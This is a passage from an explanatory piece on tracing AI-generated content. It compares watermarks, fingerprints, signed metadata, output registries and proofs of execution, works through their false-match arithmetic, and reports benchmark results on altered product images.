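| Passive fingerprint | The output resembles one generator's outputs more than others' | Nobody, if the auditor can collect reference outputs | Close relatives, editing, forgery |
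| Watermark | The output carries a particular signal | Whoever runs the generator | Editing removes the signal, or a forger adds it to other content |
| Signed metadata | A known signer vouched for this exact file | The provider, and each platform that passes the file on | A screenshot or an upload strips it |
| Registry of stored outputs | Someone stored this item or a near-duplicate | The provider, for every output | Nobody stored the item, or the match is a different but similar item |
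| Proof of execution | The provider ran a specified model on a specified request | The provider, during operation | A text found elsewhere has no proof attached |

A watermark has one large advantage over a passive fingerprint, which is that the auditor can calculate its false acceptance rate. Suppose the watermark carries n bits and the auditor requires at least k of them to match the expected ones. If unmarked content decodes to random bits, the chance of a false match is

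P = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. For PixelSeal, an image watermark with 256 bits, requiring 167 matches gives about 1 in 1.6 million. Nobody has to collect millions of test images, although the calculation depends on the bits being random. The decision rule matters too. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, another watermark's built-in detector reported a signal in at least one version of 6% to 15% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. When the team required a match with the expected bits instead, it found no false matches.

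A registry search compares the content fingerprint of a file with that of every stored item, so the errors add up:

expected false matches per search = N · p

where N is the number of stored items and p is the false match rate per comparison. The same sum applies to an auditor who checks one text against 50 enrolled generators. With a false acceptance rate of 1% for each, a text from an unknown source would produce 0.5 false matches on average. If the errors are independent, about 39% of such texts would produce at least one.

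Kazempourradi and colleagues tested registries at p = 1 in 10 million, which gives about 0.01 false matches per search of their 98,985 product photographs. They altered stored images in 35 ways, including compression, cropping and rotation, and measured how often each method still found the original.

| Method | Type | Altered images matched |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | Encoder trained to detect copies | 75.5% |
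| SSCD | Metric learning on copies | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B | General-purpose embedding | 65.0% |
| PDQ | Hand-designed code | 49.5% |

A registry of ten million items would need a false-match rate of about 1 in a billion to keep the number of false matches the same. The benchmark could not measure rates that low, even with about 2.7 billion comparisons to set the thresholds.

Near-duplicate images hurt the results more than the choice of method did. Many products in the catalogue shared a design, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. When Kazempourradi and colleagues counted these as separate items and allowed false matches on 1% of searches, no method found more than 24% of the altered images. Checking whether the details of two pictures lined up did not help, because those of near-duplicates do too. A registry of AI outputs would have the same problem whenever two models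 write the same sentence. The team advises treating a match as a pointer to a record that someone still has to confirm.

Combining methods recovers more copies. In the same benchmark, a watermark identified 62% of altered images, a DINOv2 embedding identified 61%, and at least one of the two identified 69%. Adding a watermark can change an image's fingerprint. After watermarking, one standard fingerprint code no longer matched the original for 62% of images, so a registry should store the fingerprint of the watermarked version that the provider publishes.

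Cryptographic proof of execution gives the strongest evidence about a live service. The provider attaches a mathematical proof that a specified model produced the answer, and anyone can check it without trusting the provider. Producing these proofs used to be impractically slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by checking only a small fraction of requests, which slowed the service by less than 1%.

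A small sample can be enough because a cheating provider does not know which requests the auditor will check. If the provider uses another model for a share f of requests, the chance of catching at least one in n random checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 10% and n = 50, this is 99.5%. But the provider has to take part, and the proof covers only requests made through its service. For a paragraph found online without a watermark, metadata or a stored copy, an auditor has only the passive fingerprint and its measured error rates.
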